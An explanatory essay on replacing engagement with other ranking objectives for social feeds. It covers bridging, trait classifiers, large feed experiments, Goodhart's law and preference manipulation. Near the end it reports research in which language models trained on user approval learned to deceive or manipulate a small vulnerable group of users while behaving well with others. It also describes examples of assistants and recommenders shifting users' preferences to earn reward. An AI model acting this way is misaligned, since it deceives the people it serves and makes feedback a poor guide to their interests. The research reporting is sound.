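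When votes are scarce, a language model can estimate them. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested a ranking system called Diverse Approval, which used GPT-4o-mini to estimate how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post, on a scale from 1 to 5. A post counted as bridging if both scores were at least 3, and posts with a higher minimum score got priority. This method can score a post as soon as it appears. However, the team did not systematically check the estimates against the opinions of real Republicans and Democrats, and the estimates may reflect stereotypes of both. The prompt also mixes value with engagement, although people can find a post engaging without thinking it valuable.

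Designers can also ignore approval and score traits of the text. Two other rankers in the same trial used Google's Perspective API, a service best known for detecting abusive comments. Google had extended it to recognise compassion, curiosity, respect, reasoning, personal stories and affinity, which means a reference to shared interests or outlooks. The simpler ranker sorted posts by the average of these six scores. The other one used the formula

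score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

where each term is an average. "Persuasion" is the designers' name for fearmongering, stereotyping and a cluster of related traits that includes moral outrage and scapegoating. "Toxicity" covers insults, threats and attacks on people's identity.

This method can score comments that nobody has voted on, and anyone can inspect the list of traits. But a classifier may not detect the trait it is named after. The researchers dropped a seventh trait, nuance, because its classifier mostly responded to the length of a comment, even though in testing it had scored comments with nuance above those without it in 88% of pairs.

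Traits also describe a post's style more than its accuracy. Suppose a tenant posts an accurate, furious account of an illegal eviction, which scores 0.4 for bridging, 0.5 for persuasion because of its moral outrage, and 0.2 for toxicity. Its total is 0.4 − 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.05. A courteous post wrongly claiming that the new law bans all rent increases might also score 0.4 for bridging, but only 0.1 for persuasion and nothing for toxicity. Its total would be 0.35, so it would rank well above the tenant's accurate post.

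### Controversial topics and minority reasons

Milli, Thorburn and colleagues studied the effects of bridging, or ranking by cross-group approval, in a dataset of 70 million links shared on Facebook. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, they found that a simple version of bridging can put links from higher-quality sources at the top, but can also push down links about controversial topics.

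An example with invented numbers shows how both effects can come from the same rule. Each post's score is the lower of its two approval rates:

| Post | Tenants who approve | Landlords who approve | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A soup recipe | 80% | 78% | 78 |
| A friend's holiday photo | 72% | 75% | 72 |
| An explanation of the new rent law | 70% | 55% | 55 |
| A tenant's account of an illegal eviction | 85% | 30% | 30 |
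| An insult to landlords | 60% | 5% | 5 |

The insult ranks last, as a designer would hope. But if the feed has room for only two posts, it shows the soup recipe and the photo, and nothing about housing. It omits even the explanation of the law, which is the most widely acceptable post on a disputed subject.

Milli and colleagues suggest that a platform may need to take topics into account to keep them represented. For example, it could reserve one of the two places for housing and compare housing posts only with one another, in which case the explanation would appear.

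This protects the topic but not every position on it. The tenant's account of the eviction still ranks below the explanation, although a tenant facing eviction may have more reason to read the account. Landlords might disapprove of the account because it is unfair or because it is true and embarrassing, and their votes would look the same either way. Approval rates also don't measure how strong people's reasons are. A post explaining how to get a wheelchair ramp installed may matter a great deal to 2% of tenants and not at all to anyone else, so it would score close to zero even though nobody objects to it.

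When a feed picks a few posts from well over a thousand candidates, hardly anyone sees a post with a low rank. That gives some basis for the word "censors" in the paper's title, though it may seem too strong because people can still publish the post and others can look for it. Bridging does give people with a grievance a way to be heard by their opponents without provoking them, as they mostly have to do under engagement ranking. A tenant who describes the eviction in terms that landlords accept will reach more landlords. But the tenant must win approval from the people the complaint is about, and some complaints are worth hearing even if those people never approve.

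A platform could reduce the harm by using bridging only for posts from strangers and ranking posts from accounts the user follows by some other measure. Diverse Approval did almost the opposite, replacing political and social posts anywhere in the feed, even those written by friends, with posts from a list made up largely of news outlets, civil society organisations and politicians. It protected politics as a topic by ensuring that at least 15% of the posts it handled were about political or social issues. But from mid-November 2024 the replacements also had to be of national interest, which would exclude a post about one city's rent law even if many landlords and tenants approved of it.

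### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray and colleagues chose Diverse Approval and two other rankers through a competition judged by experts, and added the two Perspective rankers themselves. They tested all five with a browser extension that changed people's feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025, around the US presidential election. More than 255,000 people began the screening survey and about 17,000 installed the extension. The sample consists of the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week, including 2,729 in a control group that saw each platform's usual ranking.

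The competition's other two winners selected posts without using approval. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that GPT-4o judged ideologically surprising, such as a report that Texas was producing more solar energy than California. Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, matched to subjects the user had already seen. These posts made up at most 15% of the feed.

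The main result combines all five rankers, as the researchers had planned. Their index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations (SD), which is statistically significant at the 5% level. The index combines a feeling thermometer, on which people rate their warmth towards each party's voters from 0 to 100, with questions about how comfortable they are having friends from each party. The thermometer gap between people's own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 points, from an average of about 40, but this change is significant only at the 10% level.

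Stray and colleagues point out that this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the effect would undo two and a half years of growth. They also cite a review in which other attempts to reduce polarization lowered it by 5.4 points on average. Most of those were one-off exercises whose effects may not last, whereas a platform can run a ranking system indefinitely.

The table shows each ranker's effect compared with the control group. Polarization and experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes per day. A dagger marks results significant at the 5% level.

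| Ranker | Polarization | Reported experience | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging traits | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Bridging traits minus persuasion and toxicity | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
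| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

Of the five rankers, Diverse Approval is the closest to cross-group approval, and it had no significant effect of its own on polarization. Its effect could plausibly lie between a fall of 0.046 and a rise of 0.024, so it may have worked as well as the best ranker or not at all. Even a clear failure would not show that ranking by real cross-group approval fails, because the system relied on a model's unchecked predictions of approval and a limited stock of replacement posts. Add News reduced polarization most, without measuring approval or removing anything.

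The changes in time are small in absolute terms, but people spent only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook in the browser, three on X and two on Reddit. An extra 0.32 minutes on X is therefore roughly a 10% increase. Stray and colleagues conclude that bridging need not conflict with a platform's business, at least on X.

The combined figures for time seem to reflect mainly the two Perspective rankers, whose own reported figures are almost identical. Weighting all five rankers by their number of users gives an average increase on X of only about 0.13 minutes. The other three rankers started a month later, and the statistical model compares people only with others who are equally far into the trial on the same date. It counts the control group's days from the earlier start, so users of the later rankers probably have no control users to be compared with. Diverse Approval, whose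 users spent half a minute less on X each day, therefore seems to have had little or no influence on the combined figure.

Several other outcomes did not change significantly, including well-being, knowledge of the news and support for political violence. Trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100. People's feelings about the parties shifted slightly, but their empathy for the other party did not change significantly. This is more troubling for bridging, because one of the empathy questions asked whether people found it difficult to see things from that party's point of view, which is close to the "mutual understanding" in the definition.

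About half of the shift in feelings came from people liking their own party less, and the rest came from liking opponents more. Neither change was significant on its own.

Users also reported slightly worse experiences. The researchers asked whether people had recently learned something useful on each platform, had a meaningful connection with someone, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something bad for the world. An index of the answers fell by 0.038 SD, and the statistical evidence for this fall is stronger than for the fall in polarization. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the fall in the index, which was concentrated among Democrats, who made up 62% of the sample.

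Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news upsets people, that people find posts contradicting their assumptions unpleasant, and that the rankers may have replaced posts people valued. The last explanation fits Challenging Stereotypes better than Add News, which only added posts. The ranker that demoted toxic posts did not significantly lower reported experience, so making a feed less polarizing doesn't necessarily make it worse to use.

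The trial probably understates what a platform could achieve, because it did not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. It also could not test how creators would respond if a whole platform changed its ranking. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, although the rankers do not seem to have affected who dropped out.

### Demoting hostile posts and extreme users

In the Perspective trials, the ranker that subtracted persuasion and toxicity reduced polarization more than the one that only rewarded good traits, though the difference was not significant. This raises the possibility that showing fewer hostile posts reduces polarization more than showing more conciliatory ones.

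Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues directly tested the effects of hostile posts in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025). The study used a language model to flag political posts on X that expressed at least four of the eight anti-democratic attitudes Jia and colleagues had used in their mock feed. Such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds before the experiment.

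The trial ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans. A browser extension changed their feeds during the last seven days. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed, so the treated group saw 91% fewer of them than its control group. In the other, with 529 people, it added flagged posts that suited the reader's own politics.

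People who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-point thermometer, and people who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder. These estimates are very uncertain (the range for the first is 0.15 to 4.06), but because opposite changes had opposite effects, it is more likely that the posts were responsible. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts were also about five points less angry and four points less sad on a 100-point scale. These differences were no longer significant after the trial ended.

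The changes did not significantly affect time spent, likes or reposts, although Piccardi and colleagues accept that a larger study might find small effects. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X.

The 2.1 degrees in this study include only warmth towards opponents, while the 1.5 points in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge also include people's cooling towards their own party. Stray and colleagues compare the two figures, but the trials probably differed by more than this in how much they improved feelings towards opponents. One possible reason for the difference is that Piccardi and colleagues recruited only people who saw a fair amount of politics on X, and did so in the middle of an election campaign.

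William Brady and colleagues also tested the effects of reducing hostility in a feed, in an experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Their study appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, they randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, and the second was chronological. The third, called "diversified extremity", demoted toxic posts and people who post extremely often, and promoted constructive posts.

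Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, as the researchers had designed it to. In the published peer reviews of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, one referee said that measuring such content in the planned study was almost a check that the algorithm worked. The referees also doubted that the planned groups of about 530 people were large enough to detect changes in partisan animosity. One noted that an earlier experiment with more than 17,000 people had found effects of only 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations. The final study was larger than planned, but not by enough to remove that concern.

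The results on users' beliefs and enjoyment are more informative. People with the engagement feed underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts, and people with the diversified feed judged this more accurately. After the election, people with the diversified feed also enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed. Bluesky's users lean left, so it is uncertain whether these results would hold on a more divided platform.

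These live trials are encouraging evidence for feeds with less hostility, but much weaker evidence for ranking posts by cross-group approval, because none of them ranked posts by the approval of real people on both sides.

### Reasons as a consumer and as a citizen

Real cross-group approval reflects people's judgements of a post, at least if they approve of posts because they find them worthwhile. A model's guess about how an average Republican or Democrat would react is not based on anyone's judgement of that post. Trait scores are derived from human ratings, but the raters judged whether other comments sounded compassionate or well reasoned, not whether this post deserved attention.

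These measures depend little on the individual user. Diverse Approval drew its replacement posts from the same pool for everyone. When the tenant buys a flat, posts about rent keep their scores, because the views of the average Democrat and the average Republican haven't changed. If someone proves that a post is false, real approval might fall as voters learn of it, but a trait score would stay the same, because the post would be just as polite.

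The trials also cannot show whether a platform would keep bridging if it reduced retention. Stray and colleagues recommend bridging partly because it seems to reduce engagement only slightly, which is a good reason to try it but is not evidence of what a company would do if the reduction were large. Diverse Approval cut the time people spent on X in the browser by about a sixth, and a platform that decides what to launch by looking at time spent would probably have dropped it within weeks. Even less is known about how creators would optimize their posts for these rankers, because they had no reason to do so when only a few thousand people were using them.

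Even a large fall in polarization would not by itself show that a feed gave its users what they have reason to want. Warmer feelings towards opponents benefit society, but a feed could produce them by hiding accurate reports of what those opponents had done. On Klenk's view, a feed that promotes whatever makes people feel warmer towards opponents is manipulative for the same reason as one that promotes whatever makes them reply, which is that it chooses posts for their effect on the user. The worse experience that users reported makes this objection more pressing, because some of the questions they answered were about things people plainly have reason to want from a feed, such as learning something useful.

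One reply is that people have reasons as citizens as well as consumers. Someone may enjoy seeing a political opponent insulted but also want to live in a country where opponents can still compromise after an election. Their own feed makes almost no difference to that, so when they choose for themselves, they may as well enjoy the insult. If everyone does this, they can all end up with a kind of politics that few of them want. People could therefore have good reason to support a ranking rule that makes their own feed slightly less enjoyable, just as many vote for a tax they would never pay voluntarily.

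This may also explain why the Americans surveyed by Rathje and colleagues opposed amplifying divisive content, while the Twitter users in the 2023 audit said yes to many posts attacking the other side. The survey respondents may have answered as citizens and the Twitter users as consumers.

The reply justifies less than it may seem to, because citizens need more from a feed than warmth toward each other. They also have reason to know what is going on, to hear from people the majority would rather ignore, and sometimes to be angry. A feed that reduced polarization by avoiding controversial topics would serve them badly. By this standard, the improved beliefs about other people in the Bluesky experiment matter more than a few degrees on a feeling thermometer, because they left users better informed about their fellow citizens. The rankers in the larger trial produced no gain in empathy or news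 knowledge, which counts against them.

Civic goals also compete with users' private goals. Graff's Alice wants to spend her evenings learning French, but Diverse Approval would have added politics to her feed if less than 15% of it had been political. She may have a duty to follow public affairs, but hardly every time she opens an app. Ovadya thinks neither the company nor the designers of the ranking system should have the final say on how much of her attention should go to public affairs, and proposes "platform democracy", in which the people a platform affects decide together what its ranking should reward. They could be asked whether they would accept a somewhat less useful feed in exchange for slightly warmer relations between the parties.

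## What happens to the new measures when they become targets

If a whole platform ranked by survey answers, declared values or cross-group approval, creators would learn what scored well and post more of it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. People now call it Goodhart's law and usually take it to mean that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

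In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms that can produce this result, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) also lists. The mildest can occur without anyone behaving badly.

### Picking the highest score

Suppose a survey measures each post's true value to the user with some error, so that the post's score is the sum of the value and the error. The two are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Because they contribute equally to the variation in scores, error makes up half of a high score on average.

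| Posts to choose from | Score of the top-scoring post | Its true value | True value of the best post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Searching 1,000 posts instead of 10 doubles what the user gets, so optimizing the score is still worthwhile. But the gap between score and value also doubles, from 1.09 to 2.29. A platform that treated the score as the true value would overestimate its success more and more as it searched more posts. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest form of the problem to overcome, because anyone who knows how large the errors usually are can lower the scores to compensate. Community Notes does something similar when it holds down the scores of notes with few ratings.

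El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on how common very large errors in the measure are. Such errors are rare when errors follow a bell curve. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises such results as showing that optimization stays useful if extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimization becomes useless and then harmful.

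*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how optimizing for a measure can do harm. A language model gives one of three answers. Two are common and have true values of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears only 2% of the time and is worth 0.4, but the measure overrates one of its features. The measure scores the three answers at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. An answer sampled from the model is worth 0.743 on average, while the one with the highest score is worth 0.4. The measure still correlates positively with value across the model's usual answers, so someone who checked only the correlation would find nothing wrong.

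### When creators can manufacture the error

In the example of the 1,000 posts, suppose ten authors each use a trick that adds five points to their post's score without changing its value. The highest-scoring ordinary post still scores about 4.58, but the highest-scoring doctored post scores 2.18 + 5 = 7.18 on average, so it nearly always ranks first. It is worth only 1.09 on average, less than half the value of the top post before the trick.

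Tricks often make posts worse, because they take up effort or space. If this one lowers a post's value by two points and still raises its score by five overall, the top post is worth −0.91, which is less than a post picked at random. Once all 1,000 authors have copied the trick, it no longer gives anyone an advantage and the ranking works normally again. But the top post is worth 0.29 instead of 2.29, and any author who gives up the trick disappears from the feed.

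Creators learn to raise their scores by copying what successful posts have in common. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of long answers, which may be better on average only because informative answers tend to be long, so padding an answer does not make it more informative. Similarly, an explanation of a rent law might get good survey ratings because its author has read the law. If it also has a calm tone and a numbered list, other creators can quickly copy those features without reading the law.

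In *CHASE*, Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of copying for AI search, where a language model ranks documents. In each of 20 rounds, they compared the top tenth of documents with the rest on 25 features, such as length and the density of citations. They picked the five features that best predicted success, and a second model rewrote about 29% of the losing documents to resemble the winners. A third model judged quality. At the start, documents that resembled the winners also tended to be slightly better. This correlation weakened in all six subject areas, by between 0.018 and 0.107. In three of the areas, the researchers also rewrote documents towards random features, and the correlation fell much less or not at all.

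The documents did not generally get worse. The simulation is better evidence of the direction of the drift than of its speed. It may understate the danger, because the rewriting model was instructed to preserve the facts and invent nothing, a rule real creators do not follow. It may also overstate the danger, because the simulated creators knew exactly which features improved their ranking and the ranking model never changed in response.

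### Two selves and the moment of asking

A measure can also fail because the users whose behaviour it records have conflicting preferences. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a bowl of potato crisps at a party. A host who sees an empty bowl may conclude that the guests want more, when some of them were hoping that somebody would take it away. Like the host, the platform in the paper's model wants to make its users happy but can observe only how much they consume.

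Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the model counts only the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. Four quantities describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- W is the value of whatever else the person could be doing.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. The authors call this the content's span.
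- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. They call this moreishness.

A visit has two phases. Until the reflective self has had enough, the user sees 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that the user stays only while the impulsive self is hooked, which lasts for p/(1 − p) items on average, and loses W on each. So

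items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self foresees all this and doesn't open the app if the net value would be negative. For example, if v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, then making the content more moreish has the following effects:

| Moreishness (p) | Items seen | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
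| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

A platform that tracked only the measure in the middle column would see steady progress until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging feed is not the best one for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best feed or have a longer span and lower value. In a summary of the paper, Raghavan (2022) illustrates the second case with someone looking for a tutorial. One clear video would solve the problem in five minutes, but a series of confusing ones would produce far more watch time.

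Maximising engagement comes close to maximising value if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. The authors call such content salad. A platform can't tell salad from crisps by how long people stay, because sessions lengthen in both cases. The authors suggest using surveys instead. If people's ratings of their sessions rise with length at first and then fall, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

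They do not model a survey as the ranking objective, but in their terms one would work well if the reflective self always answered and took W into account. A question shown in the middle of scrolling may well reach the impulsive self instead. A question about satisfaction also leaves out W, since a video can be satisfying and still be worse than going to bed. "Was this worth your time?" at least prompts people to think of the alternative. A survey therefore removes some of the error in engagement, and the error that remains depends on the question's timing and wording.

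Asking people the next day about their whole evening would come closer to measuring net value, but a platform could learn little from a single answer about which of 200 videos to show less. It also can't simply minimise the time that people regret, because, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, that time is zero for people who never visit.

### Changing the user to fit the measure

A recommender can also raise its score by changing users' tastes to make them easier to please. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied this with simulated users whose tastes changed in response to what they saw. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so a recommender could serve them better. One recommender maximised the value of the user's next choice, and another planned over a series of choices.

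The researchers scored the chosen items by the user's tastes at the time, by the tastes the user had started with, and by the tastes the user would have developed from random recommendations:

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one choice ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, scored on all three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

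The recommender that planned ahead satisfied its users most, but only after it had shifted their tastes toward ones that were easier to satisfy. Judged by their original tastes, its recommendations had slightly negative value. Carroll and colleagues call the score in the first column engagement, but in the simulation it measures how well an item suits the user at that moment. The problem would therefore affect a perfectly accurate satisfaction survey as well as clicks.

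One proposed remedy is a trust region, a set of changes in taste that designers choose to treat as safe. The safe changes here are no change at all and the change that random recommendations would produce, which is used as a proxy for how tastes would develop without the system. A recommender can still change tastes in other ways, but it scores lower if its recommendations would not also have suited the "safe" tastes. To apply this before launch, a platform would train a model on users' past choices and use it to simulate their responses to a new ranking. In the experiments, these estimates were sometimes quite inaccurate, but they ranked the recommenders correctly.

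Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but 5.28 is 30% below 7.49, a drop that few companies would consider small. They also chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and they say that nobody has measured how much of it happens in practice. The simulation shows that a satisfaction target can reward a system for changing people, but it doesn't show whether this happens in any existing feed.

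### Preferences about one's own preferences

The trust region treats every unfamiliar change as suspect. Ashton and Franklin (2022) object, in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, that people welcome some of the changes a recommender causes. Suppose Graff's Alice comes to love French films because her feed kept suggesting them. Her tastes are now far from where they started and from where random videos would have taken them, but she had hoped for this change.

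Ashton and Franklin argue that a system has to know people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences, to tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones. Someone with a guilty pleasure likes a programme but wishes they didn't, while one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. People also have preferences about how their tastes change, and may be glad to acquire a taste through study but not through someone else's scheming. Meta-preferences closely resemble the second-order desires in Brown's account of authenticity. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a person, much as film ratings warn viewers in advance.

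They concede that a system could then try to change the meta-preferences. This should be harder because meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but nobody knows how much harder. Asking about still higher levels of preference would only repeat the problem. It may help more to ask how the change came about. A landlord who changes their mind about evictions after reading an accurate account has responded to a reason, whereas one who has seen the same slogan 400 times may not have. Klenk's view depends on this distinction, which no score computed from the landlord's present or past preferences can capture.

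### What satisfaction rewards in a system that plans ahead

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses such incentives more generally. In one example, a woman with health problems asks an AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If the assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries earns more reward than encouraging her to eat well, so that she eats badly but is sincerely content.

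In another example, a recommender can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first conspiracy video scores −100 points because Bob hates it, and each later one scores 100 because by then he loves them. A system that looks at least three videos ahead will convert him. The paper proves a more general version for a simple model in which a person's preferences can change once and cannot change back. If the changed person can be more satisfied in the long run than the original person ever could be, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

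Planning less far ahead does not fully solve the problem. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but destroys trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next click is not penalized for showing it. This was one reason YouTube experimented with longer horizons. Systems with short horizons can also shift people's tastes without planning to, as the recommender that looked one choice ahead did in the 2022 simulation, though less strongly.

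Holding the system to what people originally wanted does not help either. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one and pull him back if he began to have doubts. The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds problems with all of them. Some reward unwanted influence, and others are so restrictive that in many situations the only acceptable action is to do nothing.

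The survey models that platforms have described predict a person's answer about one video, which limits the incentive to change people. But companies also choose between versions of a ranking by comparing their results over weeks or months. If they kept whichever version produced the most positive survey answers after six months, they would sometimes select one that had changed the people answering, even if no part of the software was optimized to change them.

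### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook has already replaced its objective once with a measure meant to reflect what people value. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that his product teams would shift from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interaction". In practice Facebook gave less weight to passive behaviour such as clicks and more to shares, reactions and comments.

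Interactions are easy to count, but it is hard to tell whether they mean anything to the people involved. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) quotes an internal document explaining how the new score treated posts by newspapers and politicians. Because Facebook had designed the score to boost interaction between friends, "it doesn't value whether you'll like a piece of content". It rewarded posts that users would probably share for their friends to react to. An article that started a quarrel among a user's friends could therefore count for much more than one the user read with interest and then closed. The paper also cites reports that Facebook made the change to increase engagement, so the company may have been satisfied with this result.

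Their mathematical model suggests why this could spread extreme content. Each user has a rough idea of the truth about some question and chooses which news items to click partly by how high they rank. Users "highlight" items close to their own opinion by liking or sharing them, and people with extreme opinions do this more often. When the platform gives highlights more weight, extreme items rise, more people click on them, and extreme users find more to highlight. Engagement, misinformation and polarization all increase. If everyone were equally likely to highlight items, the same change would move accurate items up, because most people's opinions are near the truth. The harm therefore depends on who reacts, and the authors think that giving highlights more weight may work well for film recommendations or reviews of a service, even though it does harm in politics.

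They also looked for the effect in surveys. In Italy, they compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who did not, before and after the change. The share of internet users who placed themselves outside the moderate centre rose by 4.6 to 5.8 percentage points relative to the others, from a starting level of 36% across the sample. In the United States, the share of Facebook users with very liberal or very conservative views rose by 4.4 to 7.3 points relative to users of other social media, from 19%. Affective polarization rose in Italy by about 0.12 standard deviations. (The article's text says 0.9, but its own table gives the smaller figure.)

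This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The Italian survey did not ask about Facebook, so the researchers used internet use as a proxy. Italy also held a general election in March 2018, which may have affected people who follow politics online differently from others, even though the results held when the researchers left out the months before the vote. The American surveys were months or years apart. The findings also seem to conflict with the experiment by Guess and colleagues, which detected no effect of ranking on affective polarization. Germano and colleagues reply that the experiment was short and changed the feeds of only a few users, whereas the 2018 change affected everyone, including the people who wrote the posts. That is a fair point, but a change that affects everyone is also hard to study.

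### Who can push on each measure

The replacements differ in who can distort them and at what cost.

| Measure | Who can push on it | How cheaply | How the drift would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | Creators, by attracting the likes and shares from which models predict answers; the platform, by choosing the question | Cheaply for creators, almost free for the platform | Predicted answers improve, but new answers from a random sample do not |
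| Declared values | Creators, by adding the language of popular values; the platform, by setting the default weights | Very cheaply, since a language model can rewrite any post | Posts score higher on a value, but readers see no more of it in them |
| Cross-group approval | Organised raters with accounts on both sides; writers who tune their tone | Expensively for raters, cheaply for writers | Approval holds steady while fact-checkers find more errors, or disputed subjects disappear |

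Organised groups have the most to gain from bridging, as the attempts to manipulate notes show, but they also have to work hardest. They can't arrange to receive a random survey or change another person's sliders. Creators can game all three measures more easily, because they can act alone and see which posts succeed. Declared values look the most vulnerable to creators, since the score depends on the text of a post and creators don't have to convince any reader.

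Average scores may hide harm to a small group of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. A personalised feed could similarly learn to manipulate a few users while most people's answers remained a good guide to value. *PROXIMA* (2026), a method for testing proxies, therefore looks for groups of users for whom a measure is misleading even though it works well overall.

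### Better without being perfect

Although the survey overstates the value of the posts it selects, ranking by it can still serve users better than ranking by engagement. Suppose that engagement measures the value of those 1,000 posts with errors three times as large as the survey's. The post with the most engagement is then worth about 1.0 on average, compared with 2.29 for the post with the best survey score.

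Several imperfect measures can work better than one. If a platform averages four measures, each with independent errors as large as the survey's, the value of the top post rises from 2.29 to 2.90, out of a possible 3.24. The average is also harder to cheat. A trick that adds five points to one measure adds only 1.25 to the average, so the best doctored post now scores about 2.97 and the best ordinary post about 3.62. The ordinary post usually ranks first, and creators have much less reason to learn the trick. Carroll and colleagues used the same idea in 2022 when they added up scores from three versions of a user's tastes, which they describe as hedging their bets about what a change in preferences is worth.

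The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the trick works on only one measure. Real measures often share their errors. A model that predicts survey answers from likes will overrate many of the same posts as a count of likes. A polite but false post about the rent law might get a good survey rating, express a popular value and win approval from both landlords and tenants, because all three depend on readers who haven't checked whether it's true. A fifth measure of what readers think would do little about that post, but even a rather unreliable check of its accuracy could help.

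## How to check a replacement objective before and after launch

Judging a new ranking objective requires evidence other than the score it maximizes. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), written by 16 researchers and practitioners convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, sets out much of what this involves. The report calls on platforms to optimize for long-term user value, meaning what users want when they deliberate and look ahead. Each platform can choose how to measure this, so someone has to check whether the chosen measure works.

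### Before launch

Before a video platform ranks by predicted answers to "Was this worth your time?", its staff should write down what a "yes" stands for, such as the viewer still being glad a week later to have watched the video. They should also record which other questions they tried and how they chose among them. Bakhshi and colleagues published Meta's comparison of three survey questions, which is the only reason outsiders know that Meta judged them by how well they predicted next-day visits.

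Moehring and colleagues want platforms to publish their metrics for long-term user value and the targets they set for the teams that build the ranking. When they reviewed platforms' disclosures in early 2025, they found no information about either. Because a company could publish one set of targets and give its staff another, Moehring and colleagues suggest letting an independent auditor check whether the two match.

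The platform then needs to know what people's answers depend on. Bakhshi and colleagues interviewed eight people for about half an hour each, asking what the question meant to them and how they had decided on an answer. Interviews like these can show that people understand a question, but not that their answers change when a video's merits change. An experiment can test that. The platform could show randomly chosen groups the same explanation of a rent law under different conditions, with results like these invented ones:

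| Condition | Viewers who say "yes" | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Original video | 70% | 68% |
| Viewers learn that parliament has repealed the law | 35% | 68% |
| The creator has bought thousands of fake likes | 72% | 81% |

People's answers change in response to the repeal but hardly change in response to the fake likes, so the question seems sound. The model's output changes with the fake likes but hardly changes with the repeal, which testing the question alone would not have revealed. The feed would therefore keep recommending an outdated video and reward creators who buy likes.

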